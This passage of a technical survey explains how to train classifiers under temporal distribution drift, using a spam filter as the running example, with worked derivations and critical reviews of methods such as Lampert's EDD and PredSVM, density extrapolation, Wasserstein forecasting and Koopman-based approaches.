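De Silva and colleagues study a slightly more careful version of this procedure and let the learner use a larger family $\mathcal{H}_t$ as data accumulate. They prove that this version converges to the prospective Bayes risk under two conditions. First, the risk of the best sequence in the family must approach the Bayes risk. Second, for every sequence in the family, the average loss on past data must come close to the average loss in the future.

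The condition on past and future losses contains the assumption about drift. If the flips are regular, the sequence "alternate every month" had no errors in the past and will have none in the future. The sequence "alternate until month $T$, then stop" has the same past record but will be wrong half the time from then on. A family that contains both sequences at month $T$ breaks the condition. Both fit the past data equally well, so the provider has to choose to leave the second one out.

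The general theorem also gives no figure for how much data is enough. De Silva and colleagues derive one for drift that repeats with a known period. With twelve phases and ten candidate classifiers for each, their formula requires about 205,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a risk within 20 percentage points of the best in the family. This is a worst-case guarantee, so much less data may be enough in practice.

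The experiments use artificial streams. In the simplest, the label is the sign of a number, and the rule reverses every 20 steps. In others, images of handwritten digits or everyday objects cycle through four groups of classes, changing every 10 steps. Networks that took the time as an input approached the Bayes risk on all of them. A pooled network, a network updated on the last eight examples and a method from continual learning all did far worse.

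These tests favoured the method. The time-aware networks received the time as 50 sine and cosine waves with periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps, which included the 40-step period of every stream just described. The networks did poorly on the digits when De Silva and colleagues tried the frequencies that language models commonly use for word positions. On a stream that switched at random with probability 0.9, the time-aware network did no better than the pooled one, even with more weight on the near future. It did better when they reset that stream to the same task every ten steps, because the time then carried information about the task. De Silva and colleagues write that it remains to be seen which real applications will benefit.

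Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025) compared time inputs in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*. Sine and cosine inputs worked best on a periodic stream. Powers of time ($t, t^2, t^3, \ldots$) worked best on a stream whose classes moved steadily in one direction, but failed on the periodic stream. The choice of time input therefore determines which kind of drift the classifier can forecast.

Other results in the paper are encouraging for practical use. The time-aware network still learned when some steps had no examples and others had several. On the periodic stream it needed about 250 examples when it could train on stored data repeatedly, and nearly ten times as many when it saw each one only once. Boosted decision trees with the same time inputs converged faster than the network. (Trees with only the raw date would be a poor choice for a trend, since their output stays constant for all dates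 beyond the training data.)

A filter's own decisions can also change the mail, because spammers adapt to whatever it blocks. Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control*, extend the framework to learners whose actions affect later data. They prove that it still converges, but they leave open how much data it takes. They test it on a simulated agent looking for food on a track of seven cells, a much simpler problem than filtering spam.

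### When a trend is worth extrapolating

Most providers have a dozen or so periods, so they need a rule for small samples. Let $q_t$ be a number that describes month $t$, such as the share of spam or the weight of one word in the filter. Suppose it moves by a fixed amount $m$ each month, plus independent noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + m + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

A provider who keeps the last value forecasts $q_T$ for the next month. The error is $m + \varepsilon_{T+1}$, and its mean square is $m^2 + s^2$. To extrapolate, the provider adds the average past step,

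$$\hat m = \frac{q_T - q_1}{T-1}$$

This estimate averages $T-1$ independent steps, so its variance is $s^2/(T-1)$. The extrapolated forecast misses by $m - \hat m + \varepsilon_{T+1}$, which has a mean square of $s^2/(T-1) + s^2$. Extrapolation therefore has the lower error exactly when

$$m^2 > \frac{s^2}{T-1}$$

With ten periods, and therefore nine steps, the trend must exceed a third of the noise, $s/3$. With 37 periods, it only has to exceed a sixth, $s/6$.

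Even when extrapolation helps, the gain can be small. If the share of spam rises by 2 points a month with noise of 5 points, the trend is above the ten-period threshold of 1.7, but extrapolation reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error for the next month only from 5.4 to 5.3 points. At a horizon of $k$ months, the mean squared error is $k^2m^2 + ks^2$ without extrapolation and $k^2s^2/(T-1) + ks^2$ with it. The threshold is the same at every horizon, but the difference between the two errors grows with the square of the horizon. Six months ahead, extrapolation reduces the typical error from 17.1 to 15.8 points. If there is no trend, it raises the error from 12.2 to 15.8 points.

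The provider doesn't know $m$ and has to judge it from the estimate $\hat m$. The threshold is one standard error of $\hat m$, and noise alone often pushes the estimate past it. With ten periods, normally distributed noise and no trend, the estimated trend is larger than its estimated standard error about 35% of the time. If a provider checked the weights of a thousand words that had no trend, about 350 would seem worth extrapolating. Requiring two standard errors would cut that to about 80.

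Adding only half of the average step is a compromise. With ten periods, it is more accurate than the last value when $m$ exceeds $0.19s$ and more accurate than the full step when $m$ is below $0.58s$. A provider who suspects a weak trend is therefore usually better off with the half step.

### What a window costs

The rule so far assumes that the provider can measure $q_t$ exactly. If each month has only a small sample, part of the apparent movement is measurement error, and averaging several months reduces it. Let the true value follow a straight line with slope $m$, and let each monthly measurement have an independent error of variance $u^2$. The average of the last $r$ months lags $(r+1)/2$ months behind the next one, so its mean squared error as a forecast is

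$$\frac{u^2}{r} + m^2\left(\frac{r+1}{2}\right)^2$$

A longer window reduces the sampling error and increases the staleness. A straight line fitted to all $T$ months has no staleness here, and its mean squared error is $u^2(4T+2)/(T(T-1))$. With ten months and a measurement error of 5 points, the typical errors are:

| Trend per month | Best window | Error with that window | Error with a fitted line |
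|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 months | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 1 point | 3 months | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 points | 2 months | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 4 points | 1 month | 6.4 | 3.4 |

Fitting a line more than doubles the error when there is no trend, but when the trend is strong, even the best window has nearly twice the line's error because it doesn't forecast.

Learning theorists have studied the same trade-off for whole classifiers. In 1992 Bartlett introduced the assumption that the distribution changes by at most $\Delta$ per step, in any direction. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, measure the change by the largest difference it makes to the expected loss of any classifier in the family:

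$$\text{disc}(P, Q) = \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big| R_P(h) - R_Q(h) \big|$$

Each step supplies one labelled example, so $\Delta$ is the drift per message. They train on the last $r$ examples and bound how much worse the result is at time $T+1$ than the best classifier in the family. For a family of complexity (VC dimension) $d$, the bound has the form

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d}{r}} + (r+1)\,\Delta$$

where $C$ depends on the confidence level. The square root is the sampling error and the other term is the staleness. The best window is proportional to $(d/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$, which gives an excess error proportional to $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$. If the drift becomes eight times faster, the best window shrinks to a quarter and the excess error doubles. Collecting more old data doesn't help once the window is full.

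To use this result, the provider has to know $\Delta$. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) removes this requirement. Its algorithm starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window. Before each doubling, it compares the last $r$ examples with the last $2r$, and it stops if some classifier's average loss differs between them by more than sampling error would explain. For two classes, it makes this comparison by swapping the labels in the newer half of the $2r$ examples and training a classifier to make as few errors as possible on both halves. If one classifier does well on both, the rule has changed, because under an unchanged rule a classifier that does well on the older half would do badly on the swapped half.

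Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error bound is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. They also show that the size of each step can overstate the harm from using old data. In one of their examples, the labels in two small regions flip back and forth, so the distribution changes by $\Delta$ at every step, but past distributions are never further than $\Delta$ from the current one. A long window therefore adds very little error. If we ignore constants and sampling error, the excess error for $\Delta = 0.001$ is about 0.001, while the older analysis gives a bound of 0.1.

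*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the window with wavelets, which break a sequence down into changes at different time scales. The method shrinks the small changes, which are mostly noise, towards zero and rebuilds the latest value from the rest. With the simplest wavelets, it matches Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee and trains the classifier only once, while the number of training runs in the doubling method grows with the logarithm of the sample size. Smoother wavelets can follow a trend and had lower errors in simulations, though the paper doesn't prove that this holds in general. The method removes staleness up to time $T$ but doesn't extrapolate to $T+1$.

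Mazzetto and Upfal prove that no algorithm can do better under the same assumption, except by a constant factor. For any algorithm and any set of limits on how far past distributions may lie from the current one, some drift within those limits causes an excess error of the same order as their upper bound, with probability at least 1/8. A limit on the size of drift therefore gives no reason to forecast, but an assumption about its direction can. Mohri and Muñoz Medina note that Freund and Mansour obtained better bounds in 1997 by assuming that the distribution changes at a constant rate.

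### Checks for trend, cycle, random walk and break

A provider can start with a few numbers for each month, such as the share of spam, the average message length and the frequencies of some common words. For each number, take all pairs of months that are $k$ months apart and average the squared change. With a trend $m$, accumulating noise of variance $s^2$ and measurement error of variance $u^2$, the expected result is

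$$2u^2 + k\,s^2 + k^2 m^2$$

Plotting this against $k$ shows which term matters most. A flat line means the months differ mainly by measurement error, which favours the pooled classifier. A straight rising line suggests a random walk, where the number drifts without a preferred direction and the last value is the best forecast. If the line bends upwards, there may be a trend, and the provider can compare $\hat m$ with its standard error. With ten months there is only one pair at $k = 9$, so only the first three or four points are reasonably reliable. If the choice is still unclear, the provider can check more directly with a backtest, which forecasts recent months from earlier ones.

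Another check is to correlate each month's change with the next month's. This also works for a filter's whole list of weights, if the filter is fitted separately to each month. A trend makes the correlation positive, and a pure random walk leaves it near zero. Pure measurement error gives about −0.5, because a month that is too high by chance tends to follow a rise and precede a fall. The correlation will often be close to −0.5 for a filter with thousands of weights and little mail per month, and extrapolating the weights would then mostly extrapolate noise.

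A cycle shows up as a drop in the squared changes when $k$ reaches the cycle's length. The provider should see at least two full cycles, and preferably more, before relying on the pattern. De Silva and colleagues' simplest stream ran for 10,000 steps, or 250 cycles, but three years of monthly mail contain only three yearly cycles. A model with 50 sine and cosine inputs can fit almost any 36-month history. Unless there is enough data for a spectral model to estimate the cycle's length, it is safer to test only cycles that there is an outside reason to expect, such as weekly or yearly ones.

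It also helps to train a filter on each month and test it on all the others. Under regular flips, the resulting grid of errors has a chessboard pattern of low and high values. In a longer cycle, filters do well again on months in the same phase as their training month. After a sudden break, the grid splits into two blocks, with low errors inside each and high errors between them. Errors grow with the gap between months under both a trend and a random walk, so the grid can't replace the check on successive steps.

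A single sudden jump can look like a trend. If the share of spam stays constant for years except for one jump of 18 points, the average monthly step over ten months that include the jump is 2 points. Its estimated standard error is also 2 points, and the two are equal for a single jump of any size. A little noise can then push the estimate over the threshold. The provider should therefore remove the largest step and check whether a trend remains.

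Automatic detectors can find breaks in a continuous stream. *ADWIN*, which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent data that grows while nothing seems to change and shrinks when the data change, as *Exploiting a Stimuli Encoding Scheme of Spiking Neural Networks for Stream Learning* (2019) describes. After a break, the provider should estimate any trend only from later data, which may leave too few periods to extrapolate. Because a detector finds a break only after it has happened, the provider needs information from outside the data to prepare for the next one, such as the date when a large mail service plans to change its rules for senders.

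## Forecasting the distribution and training a classifier on the forecast

If the checks point to a trend, the provider still has to decide what to extrapolate. A line through the past values is enough for a single number, such as the share of spam, but a filter depends on thousands of word frequencies and on how they combine. Lampert's method, "extrapolating the distribution dynamics" (EDD), extrapolates all of them at once by forecasting the joint distribution of messages and labels. It represents each month of mail as a vector, learns how the vector changes from month to month, and predicts next month's vector from the latest one. The provider then trains the filter on the forecast distribution.

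### A month of mail as one vector

EDD starts from a kernel, a function $k(z, z')$ that measures how similar two examples are. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, is highest when two points coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. Every kernel corresponds to a list of features $\phi(z)$, possibly infinitely long, such that $k(z, z') = \langle \phi(z), \phi(z') \rangle$. The kernel mean embedding of a month is the average feature vector of its $n_t$ examples:

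$$\hat\mu_t = \frac{1}{n_t} \sum_{i=1}^{n_t} \phi(z_{t,i})$$

If the only features of a number $z$ were $z$ and $z^2$, the embedding would contain the month's mean and mean square. $N(0,1)$ and $N(1,1)$ would then have different embeddings, but $N(0,1)$ would have the same embedding as a lopsided distribution with the same mean and variance. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, and it gives every distribution a different embedding. The sampling error of an embedding is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as much mail.

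Nobody has to compute the infinite list. EDD needs only inner products between months, and these are average similarities over all pairs of messages, one from each month:

$$\langle \hat\mu_s, \hat\mu_t \rangle = \frac{1}{n_s n_t} \sum_{z \in S_s} \, \sum_{z' \in S_t} k(z, z')$$

### Learning the step from one month to the next

Lampert assumes that the same linear rule moves every month's embedding to the next, apart from some noise:

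$$\mu_{t+1} = A\mu_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $A$ is an operator, the equivalent of a matrix for vectors of infinite length, and the noise terms are independent with mean zero. EDD estimates $A$ by regularised least squares:

$$\tilde A = \arg\min_A \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big\lVert \hat\mu_{t+1} - A\hat\mu_t \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert^2$$

There are only $T-1$ pairs of successive months, far too few to determine $A$ without the penalty $\lambda$. The solution has a closed form, and applying it to the last embedding gives a weighted sum of embeddings that the provider already has:

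$$\tilde\mu_{T+1} = \tilde A \hat\mu_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \beta_t\, \hat\mu_t, \qquad (\beta_2, \dots, \beta_T)^\top = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} \kappa$$

The matrix $K$ contains the average similarities among months 1 to $T-1$, and the vector $\kappa$ contains the average similarity of each of those months to month $T$. As a procedure:

1. Compute the average similarity between every two of the months 1 to $T-1$, including each month with itself. This gives $K$.
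2. Compute the average similarity of each of these months to month $T$. This gives $\kappa$.
3. Add $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $K$ and solve the linear equations for $T-1$ weights.
4. Give the first weight to month 2, the second to month 3, and so on up to month $T$.
5. Divide each month's weight equally among its examples.

The first three steps describe month $T$ as a combination of earlier months. The fourth step replaces each month in that combination with the month after it. If March looked like a certain blend of January and February, April should look like the same blend of February and March. Month 1 gets no weight in the forecast because no observed month came before it.

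A provider can also give some months more weight in the regression. Lampert suggests favoring recent months, which may be more reliable, or months with more examples, whose embeddings are more accurate.

### A worked example with three months

Suppose that spam makes up 20%, 40% and 60% of the mail in months 1 to 3. To keep the numbers small, let two messages have similarity 1 if they have the same label and 0 otherwise. The average similarity between months 1 and 2 is then $0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.56$. The other entries follow in the same way:

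$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.68 & 0.56 \\ 0.56 & 0.52 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \kappa = \begin{pmatrix} 0.44 \\ 0.48 \end{pmatrix}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the weights are −1 for month 2 and 2 for month 3. The forecast share of spam is $-1 \times 0.4 + 2 \times 0.6 = 0.8$, which continues the trend exactly. This requires a negative weight, because an average with positive weights cannot exceed 60%.

Without a penalty, small errors in the data become large errors in the forecast. If the measured shares were 22%, 38% and 60%, the weights would be about −1.4 and 2.4, and the forecast would be 90% instead of 80%. Errors of two points are normal with about 500 messages a month.

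The penalty also distorts the forecast, because it pulls $A$ towards zero, and an operator of zero forecasts nothing. In his tests on artificial data, Lampert sets $\lambda = 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples per period. Even if we assume that the shares are measured perfectly, this rule changes the forecast in our example to 79% for 1,000 messages a month, 74% for 100 and 59% for 10. The last figure is below the current month's 60%, so the extrapolation has disappeared.

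Pulling $A$ towards the operator that leaves the distribution unchanged would make more sense. The provider can do this by applying the same weights to the month-to-month changes and adding the result to the last month's distribution. With ten messages a month, this gives a forecast of 76%. With a very large penalty, the forecast is the last month's distribution. Lampert's experiments don't include this variant.

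### The error bound

Lampert bounds the error of the forecast for every function $f$ in the kernel's feature space with a norm of at most 1. The difference between the true average of $f$ next month and the average under the forecast is at most

$$\lVert A \rVert\, \lVert \mu_T - \hat\mu_T \rVert \;+\; \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert \;+\; \lVert \varepsilon_T \rVert$$

To prove it, we write the error of the forecast as $A(\mu_T - \hat\mu_T) + (A - \tilde A)\hat\mu_T + \varepsilon_T$ and bound each term separately, using the fact that $\hat\mu_T$ has norm at most 1.

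The first term is the sampling error in the last month, and more mail from that month reduces it. The second is the error in the learned operator. Reducing it requires both many months and many messages, because each pair of successive months is a single observation of how mail changes. The third is the part of next month's change that doesn't follow from the current month, and no amount of past data reduces it.

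The provider can't calculate the bound because it contains the true operator and the future noise. The bound also doesn't directly limit a filter's error rate, because the error on a single message jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, while the functions in a Gaussian kernel's space are smooth.

### Training on negative weights

To train a classifier, Lampert forecasts inputs and labels together with a joint kernel:

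$$k\big((x, y), (x', y')\big) = \begin{cases} k_X(x, x') & \text{if } y = y' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Two messages count as similar only if their contents are similar and their labels agree, so the forecast can follow changes in the inputs, in the class proportions and in the rule that links inputs to labels. The forecast is a set of old labelled messages in which each message from month $t$ has weight $\beta_t/n_t$. The natural next step is to train a classifier that minimises the weighted number of mistakes on these messages.

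Lampert does this with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that computes a score $s$ for each message and blocks the message if the score is positive. Let $y$ be 1 for spam and −1 for good mail. An SVM minimises the hinge loss $\max(0,\, 1 - ys)$, summed over the messages, because minimising the number of mistakes directly is computationally hard. The total hinge loss is never smaller than the number of mistakes, and it is convex, so every local minimum is a global one.

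With negative weights, the total may have several local minima, because the negative of a convex function is concave. It is also no longer an upper limit on the weighted mistakes. Training can lower the total by making the score of a negatively weighted message more and more wrong, regardless of what next month's mail will look like.

Lampert's solution, PredSVM, relies on the fact that a two-class filter is wrong about a label exactly when it is right about the opposite one. With the loss $\ell$ that counts mistakes, this means

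$$-\ell(y, \hat y) = \ell(-y, \hat y) - 1$$

The provider flips the label of every negatively weighted message and makes its weight positive. This changes the total only by a constant, so the best filter stays the same. Because all weights are now positive, the hinge loss is convex again, and any SVM software that accepts weights for individual examples can train the filter. For more than two classes, the provider trains several two-class filters, for example one for each class against the rest.

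In the worked example, every message from month 2 gets the wrong label and every message from month 3 counts twice. Take a phrase that occurs in a fraction $a$ of spam and a fraction $b$ of good mail in every month. Letting messages with this phrase through gives a weighted error of $1.2a$ from the spam in month 3 plus $0.6b$ from the good mail in month 2, which is now labelled spam. Blocking them gives $0.8b$ from the good mail in month 3 plus $0.4a$ from the spam in month 2, which is now labelled good. The first error minus the second is $0.8a - 0.2b$, the same difference as for real mail that is 80% spam.

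This cancellation is exact when the loss counts mistakes. With the hinge loss, it holds only while the scores stay between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the contradictory labels penalise confident scores, so large negative weights also make the filter's scores less confident than the forecast justifies.

Some training methods can't use weights at all. For them, Lampert turns the forecast into an ordinary sample by herding, which picks one point at a time. The first is the point with the highest weighted similarity to the old examples. Each later point maximises

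$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} \beta_t\, \bar k_t(z) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j < n} k(z, \bar z_j)$$

where $\bar k_t(z)$ is the average similarity of $z$ to the examples from month $t$, and $\bar z_1, \dots, \bar z_{n-1}$ are the points already chosen. The second sum keeps new points away from places that the sample already covers. Herding also repairs a defect of the raw forecast, which can have negative densities, because a set of points is always a valid distribution. But it has to search all possible inputs for the best one. That is easy for a single number and can be intractable for images or text.

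### How accurate the forecasts were

Lampert first tested EDD on three artificial sequences whose next distribution was known. In the first, the proportions of two fixed bell curves changed steadily. In the second, a bell curve moved sideways by one unit per period. In the third, a bell curve became narrower. The errors below are distances between embeddings. On this scale, two bell curves of unit width that don't overlap are about 0.68 apart.

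| Examples per period | Changing proportions: last period / EDD | Moving curve: last period / EDD | Narrowing curve: last period / EDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.31 | 0.25 / 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 / at most 0.01 | 0.26 / 0.14 | 0.19 / 0.15 |
| Unlimited | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.27 / 0.09 | 0.19 / 0.07 |

With ten examples per period, reusing the last period was more accurate on all three sequences, even though the drift was perfectly regular. The results varied a lot between runs, so the smaller gaps in that row mean little. With 1,000 examples, EDD was more accurate on all three. Herding made little difference to these distances, but it did badly on Kullback–Leibler divergence when samples were small. For the narrowing curve with ten examples, the herded forecast had a divergence of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for the last period.

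For the moving curve, errors remain even with unlimited data because EDD can only return combinations of curves it has seen. For nine observed periods, the best such combination is 0.093 from the true next curve, which accounts for the whole error. Even an infinitely long history would reduce it only to about 0.085. Lampert takes the remaining errors as a sign that the true change isn't quite linear, but that can't be the reason here, because sliding every curve one unit along the axis is a linear operation.

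The test on natural data used 1,121 videos of events such as birthdays, parades and weddings. Lampert cut each video into segments of ten frames, described each segment by a set of local motion features, and forecast the last segment from the earlier ones. He reported results for twelve groups of videos with each of two kernels. EDD's forecast was closer to the true last segment than both baselines (the previous segment and all segments pooled) in 22 of the 24 comparisons. It tied in the other two, which both used the same six picnic videos.

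EDD's average distance was between 0.13 and 0.23, and it beat the better baseline by only 0.01 or 0.02. Some of that lead may come from averaging out noise rather than from extrapolation, because a segment can contain very few features and the forecast blends several segments. Comparing EDD with a weighted average of recent segments would have separated the two effects.

### Recognising cars from a later decade

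The only test of PredSVM itself uses CarEvolution, a set of 1,086 photographs of cars. The task is to tell whether a car is a BMW, a Mercedes or a Volkswagen. Lampert trained on car models introduced in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s and tested on those from 2000 to 2013. He also ran the experiment backwards, training on the later decades in reverse order and testing on the 1970s. He represented the images in two ways, with Fisher vectors, which summarise small patches of an image, and with DeCAF features, which come from a neural network.

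The preprint and the published version of the paper give different numbers for some of these tests. The baselines are SVMs trained on one source decade or on all of them together, and the table shows the best baseline in each case.

| Test | Preprint: PredSVM / best baseline | Published: PredSVM / best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, Fisher vectors | 51.5% / 51.2% | 51.5% / 51.2% |
| Forward, DeCAF | 56.2% / 52.4% | 56.2% / 52.1% |
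| Reversed, Fisher vectors | 48.5% / 46.1% | 48.1% / 49.0% |
| Reversed, DeCAF | 54.4% / 49.0% | 50.5% / 50.0% |

In the preprint, Lampert reported an improvement in every test. In the published version, PredSVM is less accurate than the pooled classifier in one test and half a point more accurate in another. All the reversed-test percentages in both versions are consistent with a test set of 206 cars. If the test set has that size, PredSVM's published advantage with DeCAF features is one car, with 104 classified correctly against 103.

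The gain of about four points in the forward test with DeCAF features is the best evidence for the method, but it isn't strong. Neither version gives error bars. At most 880 cars remain for the forward test, so each accuracy has a standard error of at least 1.7 points. Some baselines that involve no forecast also changed by three or four points between the versions. For example, the SVM trained on the 1980s and tested on the later cars fell from 48.4% to 44.9% with DeCAF features. A single gain of four points could easily be due to the same kind of variation.

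Three source decades also supply just two transitions to learn from, so the forecast has only two weights, one for the 1980s and one for the 1990s. Lampert doesn't report their values, so we can't tell whether PredSVM extrapolated a trend or only found a good blend of the two decades.

### What EDD leaves out

EDD assumes equally spaced periods and forecasts one step ahead. If a month is missing, the method treats the two-month change across the gap as a one-month change. Applying the operator repeatedly would forecast further ahead, but in the worked example without a penalty, the predicted share of spam rises from 80% to 100% and then to an impossible 120%.

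Like importance weighting, EDD only reweights old messages, so it can't help with a spelling that first appears in month $T+1$. The methods in the next section try to address this limitation by generating samples.

Finally, EDD can't detect movement that leaves the distribution unchanged. Lampert's example is a cloud of particles spread evenly around a centre and rotating about it. A method that tracked individual particles would learn their orbits, but the distribution is the same at every step, so EDD predicts no change. This is harmless for an ordinary classifier as long as the embedding includes the labels, because the best classifier stays the same if the joint distribution of inputs and labels does. If the provider forecast the inputs alone, however, EDD would miss a swap of labels.

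### Keeping the forecast a valid density

Later methods remove some of these limits. Krempl, Lang and Hofer (2019), in *Temporal Density Extrapolation using a Dynamic Basis Approach*, describe the density of one feature as a sum of bell curves at fixed positions:

$$f(x \mid t) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \gamma_j(t)\, \phi_j(x)$$

Only the weights $\gamma_j(t)$ change over time. They must be positive and add up to one, so the method converts them into logarithms of ratios, which can take any value. It then fits a polynomial in time to each logarithm, with recent data counting more, extrapolates it, and converts the results back into weights.

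If two bell curves hold 20% and 80% of the data at the first time step, 40% and 60% at the second, and 60% and 40% at the third, a straight line fitted to the log-ratios of these shares gives forecasts of 79%, 90% and 96% for the first curve over the next three steps. The forecast never exceeds 100%. The method works with any timestamps and any horizon, so it removes both of EDD's restrictions on time.

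Krempl and colleagues compared their method with EDD, using Lampert's own code, and with a version of their model whose weights are fixed. On four artificial data sets, their method was significantly more accurate than EDD at every point they forecast. EDD is designed to forecast only one step ahead, and they forecast up to a fifth of the series ahead, but EDD was already less accurate at the first point. EDD was also sensitive to its kernel width. On one series of loan data, a width that suited the early years produced a very large error later.

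The static model was much harder to beat. The ten natural series were five features of loans from a peer-lending company and the levels of five air pollutants in Skopje. The extrapolation beat the static model throughout the forecast on only one of them, the share of available credit that borrowers were using. On interest rates, it did better for the first nine months and then worse, probably because the trend reversed. On most of the others, there was little drift or the pattern went back and forth, and the static model generally did better. These results fit the trend-against-noise rule, applied here to whole densities.

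The method handles one feature at a time and doesn't use labels. A provider could fit it separately to spam and to good mail, then combine the two fits with Bayes' rule. But a filter that uses thousands of words as features would have to treat them as independent of one another. Krempl and colleagues leave classification to future work.

### Moving the mass instead of mixing the curves

Another group of methods uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution's mass has to move to turn it into another. For a single feature, this means comparing quantiles. If $Q_t(u)$ is the value below which a fraction $u$ of month $t$'s data lies, then

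$$W_2^2(P_s, P_t) = \int_0^1 \big(Q_s(u) - Q_t(u)\big)^2\, du$$

The shortest path between two distributions moves every quantile in a straight line, and the simplest forecast continues that line one more step: $Q_{T+1} = 2Q_T - Q_{T-1}$. For the bell curve that slides sideways, this forecast is exact after only two periods, while EDD's error never falls below about 0.085.

The same forecast fails on the changing proportions, which EDD predicts perfectly. Suppose the data forms two narrow bell curves, centered at −3 and 3, and the share in the one at 3 rises from 60% to 70%. In terms of quantiles, a tenth of the data has moved from −3 to 3. Continuing this movement in a straight line puts that tenth at 9, where there has never been any data, and leaves 60% at 3 instead of the correct 80%. So the choice between the two approaches should depend on whether values are shifting or groups are growing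 and shrinking, as they do when the share of spam changes.

Wasserstein paths can also end. If a distribution's spread shrinks from 2 to 1 in one step, the next step at the same rate brings all the data to one point, and going further would put the quantiles in the wrong order. *From geodesic extrapolation to a variational BDF2 scheme for Wasserstein gradient flows* (2022) discusses several ways to continue, including letting the particles pass through each other at constant speed, so that the distribution spreads out again. In one special case in *Metric extrapolation in the Wasserstein space* (2024), the particles instead move as if they stick together when they meet. It's impossible to tell which continuation is right from the data up to that point.

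Several statistical methods build on this geometry. *Conditional Wasserstein Barycenters and Interpolation/Extrapolation of Distributions* (2021) fits a regression with distributions as the outcome. If time is the predictor, the observations can be unevenly spaced, and the method can forecast any date to which the path can be extended. *Wasserstein Autoregressive Models for Density Time Series* (2020) predicts the next density from the last several, whereas EDD's rule uses only the last one. In tests on four sets of financial returns, it was the most accurate method by most measures on two, and existing methods did better on the other two.

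*Wasserstein Exponential Smoothing for Distributional Time Series Forecasting* (2026) updates its forecast after each period by moving it a fraction $\theta$ of the way towards the distribution that has just arrived. It chooses $\theta$ based on the accuracy of past forecasts. This averages out noise but doesn't follow a trend. If the data shift by $m$ per period in the same direction, the forecast ends up $m/\theta$ behind, which is never better than reusing the last period's distribution. The method would be a useful baseline on noisy data, such as Lampert's video segments.

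*A Temporal Spatial Minimax Rate for Smoothly-Varying Distributions in Wasserstein Space* (2026) assumes only that the distribution changes smoothly, and proves lower bounds on the error of any forecast past the last observation. The error in forecasting the distribution's location can't shrink faster than $M^{-\beta/(2\beta+1)}$ with $M$ observations, where $\beta$ measures the smoothness. Halving the error takes about eight times as many observations for $\beta = 1$ and almost six times as many for $\beta = 2$. To do better, a forecaster must assume more than smoothness, as EDD does with its fixed linear rule.

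### Learning which features move simply

EDD uses the features that come with its kernel, but better features can make the same drift much easier to forecast. For the sliding bell curve, the mean and the variance are enough. The mean rises by one each period and the variance stays the same, so a linear rule with a constant term forecasts both exactly.

Koopman methods look for features that change linearly even when the underlying system doesn't. *Consistent Long-Term Forecasting of Ergodic Dynamical Systems* (2023) combines these methods with kernel mean embeddings to forecast distributions many steps ahead. It assumes that the probabilities of moving from one state to another never change, which is a strong assumption to make about spammers.

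Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DisKO*, let neural networks find the features. One network turns a whole set of examples into a short vector $z$, and the order of the examples makes no difference. The vector then follows a linear equation in continuous time:

$$\dot z = Az + c$$

A second network turns the vector for any future date back into examples. It uses flow matching, which gradually transforms random noise into samples from the forecast distribution. The networks are trained to reproduce the observed sets, predict later sets from earlier ones, and keep the vectors close to the linear rule. Neither DisKO nor EDD requires matching individual examples across periods, but unlike EDD, DisKO accepts irregular dates, forecasts many steps ahead and produces ordinary samples without negative weights.

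Ma and colleagues tested it on seven data sets, including simulated flocks, ocean transport and measurements of single cells. On all seven, it had a lower Wasserstein error than eight other models of changing populations. Compared with the best of these, its error was 59% lower on a simple random process forecast 50 steps ahead, about 18% lower on each of the two sets of real cell data, and only 1% lower on simulated galaxy data. The eight competitors don't include EDD or the reuse of the last observed set, so the results don't show how much forecasting improves on not forecasting.

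Some of these data sets also contain many sequences that follow the same rule from different starting points. But a mail provider has only one history, perhaps a dozen months long, and would fit several neural networks to it. The closest test uses a series of 39 snapshots of cells, which is about three times as long.

Ma and colleagues don't train a classifier either, but *Generalizing to Evolving Domains with Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder* (2022) does, with a model called LSSAE that was designed for classification. LSSAE uses hidden variables that evolve over time to represent changes in the inputs and in the rule linking inputs to labels. To use a forecaster like DisKO for spam, the provider could forecast spam and good mail separately, forecast the share of spam, and draw training messages from the two forecasts in that proportion.

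## Making training samples for the next period

The provider can train a filter on labelled messages that resemble next month's mail, without a formula for next month's distribution. Most training software can use these messages as if they were real mail from next month. The provider can make them by altering old examples to look as they would next month or by drawing new ones from a simulator, or can select the old examples that next month's mail is most likely to resemble.

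### Moving the last examples one step

Suppose each message has two features and each class forms a round cloud with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. Month $T$ has equal amounts of good mail, centred at $(0, 0)$, and spam, centred at $(0.5, 0)$. Both centres move by $(1, 0)$ every month, so next month they will be at $(1, 0)$ and $(1.5, 0)$.

The latest classifier blocks every message whose first feature is above 0.25. Next month it will block all messages, giving an error of 50%. If the provider adds $(1, 0)$ to each message from month $T$, keeps its label and trains on the result, the cut-off moves to 1.25 and the error falls to 0.6%, the lowest possible.

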